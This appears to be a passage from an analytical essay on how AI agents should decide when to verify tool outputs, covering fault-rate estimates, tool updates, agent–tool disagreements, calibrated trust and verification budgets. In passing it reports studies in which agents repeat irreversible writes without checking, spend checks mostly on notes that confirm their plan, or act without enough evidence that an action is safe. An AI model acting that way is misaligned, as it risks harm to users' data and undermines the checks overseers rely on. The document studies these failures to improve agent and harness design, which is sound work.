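An agent learns much less from calls that nobody verified. Suppose it would notice only one in twenty of a tool's faults, because the rest are silent. Starting from a uniform prior, 50 verified calls with no faults would lower the expected fault rate from 50% to 1.9%, but 50 unverified calls with no noticed problem would lower it only to about 31%, which is worse than most real tools. Bertolino and Strigini assume in their calculations that testers detect every failure, and they note that in practice some failures can go undetected.

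A useful record also shows what kind of fault occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. It shows that a log of failures that doesn't separate needless interventions from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. An agent's log should therefore list timeouts separately from silent deletions, rather than combine them in a single "success rate".

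### After an update

A tool's record describes the version that produced it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that in services built on language models, a change to the model, its instructions, its search or its stored answers can invalidate part of an earlier assessment. Many agent tools now contain a language model. Engineers have long used the failure history of old machines to assess new ones, but Littlewood, Salako and colleagues write in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that software makes this harder.

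The old record doesn't become worthless. Suppose an agent has 50 verified clean calls when the company updates the tool. The agent gives a 90% chance that the update left the relevant code alone, and otherwise treats the tool as unknown. The expected fault rate is then

0.9 × 1/52 + 0.1 × 1/2 ≈ 6.7%.

About three quarters of that figure comes from the 10% chance that the code changed. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) describes the same effect in engineering, where uncertainty about a change often outweighs the information in the old data. Under the cost rule, the update lowers the loss at which checking becomes worthwhile from about 55 euros to 16. Verifying a few calls right after an update is therefore especially valuable. But the agent has to know about the update, and the owner of a remote tool may change it without notice.

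### When the agent and the tool disagree

Sometimes an agent has its own answer to compare with the return. Suppose it works out that a product is 1,000, and a code executor returns 1,250. Let a be the agent's error rate and t the tool's. If their errors are independent, then among the disagreements in which only one of them is wrong, the tool is at fault in a share equal to

t(1 − a) / (t(1 − a) + a(1 − t)).

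If the agent is wrong 7% of the time and the tool 0.1%, the tool is wrong in about 1.3% of their disagreements, so the agent should usually accept the tool's result. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, it is wrong in about 60% of them, and the agent should prefer its own answer. These figures exclude disagreements in which both are wrong, but including those would change them only slightly.

The 7% is realistic for arithmetic, since GPT-5.4-nano and Muse Glimmer each solved about 93% of the problems without a tool in the tests by Yang and colleagues. A faulty code executor overrode GPT-5.4-nano's correct answers in 60.2% of cases and Muse Glimmer's in 4.7%. A high override rate doesn't by itself prove bad reasoning, because an agent that expects code executors to be wrong once in a thousand calls has good reason to defer to them, and the prompt didn't reveal that this one was wrong every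 time.

This argument for deference has limits. The relevant error rate is the one for the problem at hand, and override rates count only problems that the model usually gets right. If an agent makes mistakes on simple additions as rarely as the executor does, each is equally likely to be wrong when they disagree. An agent also shouldn't accept an impossible result, such as a negative product of two positive numbers, however reliable the tool has been.

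Repeated disagreements between an agent and its executor are much stronger evidence of a broken executor than a single one. Suppose one executor in a thousand is broken and always wrong, while the others are always right. If the agent errs 7% of the time, the chance that the executor is broken is about 1.4% after one disagreement, 17% after two in a row and 74% after three. The agent can learn a lot by running a few sums it finds easy.

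A disagreement can justify a check even when deferring is the best guess. At a fault rate of 0.1%, the check in the table is worthwhile only if the potential loss exceeds about 1,110 euros. If a disagreement raises the probability of a fault to 1.3%, that threshold falls to about 84 euros.

The agent's errors and the executor's may not be independent, as with the programs that Knight and Leveson tested. An agent often writes the code that the executor runs, so if the agent misreads the question, its own answer and the code's output may be wrong in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

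### The case for trusting tools by default

Suppose an agent makes 60 calls during a task to established tools that each have a 0.1% chance of a harmful fault, and it checks every call at the costs in the table. It spends 30 euros on checks and another 30 on false alarms. It catches about one fault every 19 tasks, so each fault caught costs roughly 1,100 euros. If each check takes ten seconds, the task also takes ten minutes longer. Unless the typical fault is expensive, the user would be better off with an agent that trusted its tools.

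False alarms can also lead users to ignore true ones, an effect that R doesn't fully capture. In this example, about 98% of alarms are false because faults are so rare. Parasuraman and Riley found that people commonly neglect automation after repeated false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the real problem is. If users ignore half of the true alarms, d falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the loss must be twice as large for checking to be worthwhile.

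Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 similarly lets Claude trust the output of established programming tools unless there is clear evidence of a fault. The cost rule supports this for most calls, because p is low for heavily used tools and L is small for most single returns. But the constitution's condition depends only on evidence, which may come too late after a silent failure, while the cost rule also depends on the stakes. An agent can reasonably trust a compiler while editing a draft program, but still test the compiled program before it controls a payment system.

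The guidance also concerns only what tools return, so trusting the return from purge_drafts doesn't require an agent to assume that nothing else changed.

### Calibrated trust

Researchers studied the same problem in people long before language models used tools. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews this work and describes two opposite mistakes, using Parasuraman and Riley's terms. Misuse means relying on automation where it isn't good enough. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did this when they failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers.

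Lee and See's aim is for trust to match what the automation can do, which they call calibration. An agent that follows a code executor 99.9% of the time is well calibrated if the executor is right that often. But an agent can have the right level of trust on average and still trust the wrong calls, so Lee and See add other requirements:

- Resolution means that trust changes noticeably when capability does. An agent that gives nearly the same weight to a tested database and a volunteer's new wrapper has poor resolution.
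- Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions. An agent might trust purge_drafts to delete the right drafts but not to leave other files alone.
- Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes over time and between situations. It should fall after an update or during an outage.

The cost rule meets these requirements if the agent keeps a separate p for each kind of fault and updates it when conditions change, whereas a general instruction to be more sceptical meets none of them.

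One study in Lee and See's review suggests that people who trust automation can still be vigilant about its failures. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. The explanation may not carry over to language models.

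### Spending a limited budget

The cost rule treats each call separately, but a user may allow only a few checks per task. The agent should then use them where they prevent the most loss for the resources they use. Li cites one such method, *Verify What Matters* (Tang and Zhan, 2026), which divides a verification budget among an agent's actions according to the harm each could cause. An agent can therefore treat two calls with the same fault rate differently, as with the two currency lookups.

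Experiments in related areas suggest that selective checking saves money. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) tested agents that rely on stored notes that may be out of date. Choosing checks by the expected value of what they would reveal cost 38.3% less than checking everything, and no action this method allowed was measured as harmful. However, it let agents proceed in only 44% of cases, and the rate of harm over whole tasks was still 7%. Patel (2026), in *Anytime Verified Agents*, found that using more computation on uncertain answers cost less than always verifying, for the same reliability. Patel's tasks were mathematics, factual questions and programming, so the results concern the model's own mistakes more than faulty tools.

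*Sherlock* reduces the delay from checking by attaching checks only to the steps of a workflow where errors are most likely, and by continuing with the next steps while a check runs. For an agent with tools, continuing during a check makes sense if it can discard the later steps should the check fail. It should not, for example, send an email based on a figure it is still checking.

A budget can also be too small. In *Safe Under Budget?*, web agents running a small model sometimes completed actions without the evidence needed to know the actions were safe. The problem was clearest when the budget covered some of the checks but not all. If a dangerous write requires three checks and the budget covers two, the agent should stop and ask.

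Small risks can also add up over a long task. *CASEL* (2026) lets a call run directly only if its estimated expected harm is below a threshold, and can also keep a running total of these estimates for the task. If each unchecked call has an expected harm of 0.50 euros and the limit on the total is 20 euros, the agent can make 40 such calls before the system requires another route. The paper proves that this keeps the expected harm from unchecked calls within the limit, as long as no estimate is too low. This is hard to guarantee, because even a well-calibrated estimate is sometimes too low. In purely financial terms, the running total adds nothing to the cost rule, since the 41st call is no riskier than the first, but it is useful to a company that wants to cap its exposure in any one task.

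### Who should do the checking

The tool's maker is in the best position to prevent faults, because one repair helps every agent that uses the tool. The maker can also make checks easier. Li found that when a read-back couldn't show whether a write had succeeded, tool design explained most of the variation in duplicates. Li recommends that tool protocols include a standard argument for idempotency keys, a way to look up the status of every write, and documented limits on delays. Documentation also helped, since the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34% when Li removed the statements about slow reads from the tool descriptions. But a company that builds an agent usually can't make other companies improve their tools.

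The harness should apply the rule for deciding which calls to check to dangerous writes, because every call passes through it and it can enforce a check. It can also keep the tool's record from one task to the next and note when the version changes. Models don't seem to take more care when the stakes are higher. After an ambiguous error in Li's test, they repeated irreversible writes without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could be chance, but models following the rule would repeat irreversible writes without checking clearly less often than reversible ones.

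Models may also check the wrong things. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) builds on an earlier finding by Nakayashiki that agents that can make only a few checks use most of them on stored notes that support their current plan. They check a note far less often if it states a constraint that matters for the decision. An agent that behaved this way with purge_drafts would count the old drafts again and never open a published page.

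The model should still help decide which calls to check, because it can use the user's request to judge how much an error would matter, which other software can't easily do. A harness can recognise a currency lookup, but may not have the information to tell whether the result is for a lunch or an invoice. The model should be able to add checks to those the harness requires, but not skip any of the required ones.

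The programmer should make purge_drafts list the files it deletes, and preferably stop it from deleting shared ones. The harness should copy the affected files before any bulk deletion and require a read-back afterwards. The model should work out that published pages might use the same pictures and choose which page to open. If the programmer does nothing and the model opens the wrong page, the company can still restore the pictures from the harness's copy.
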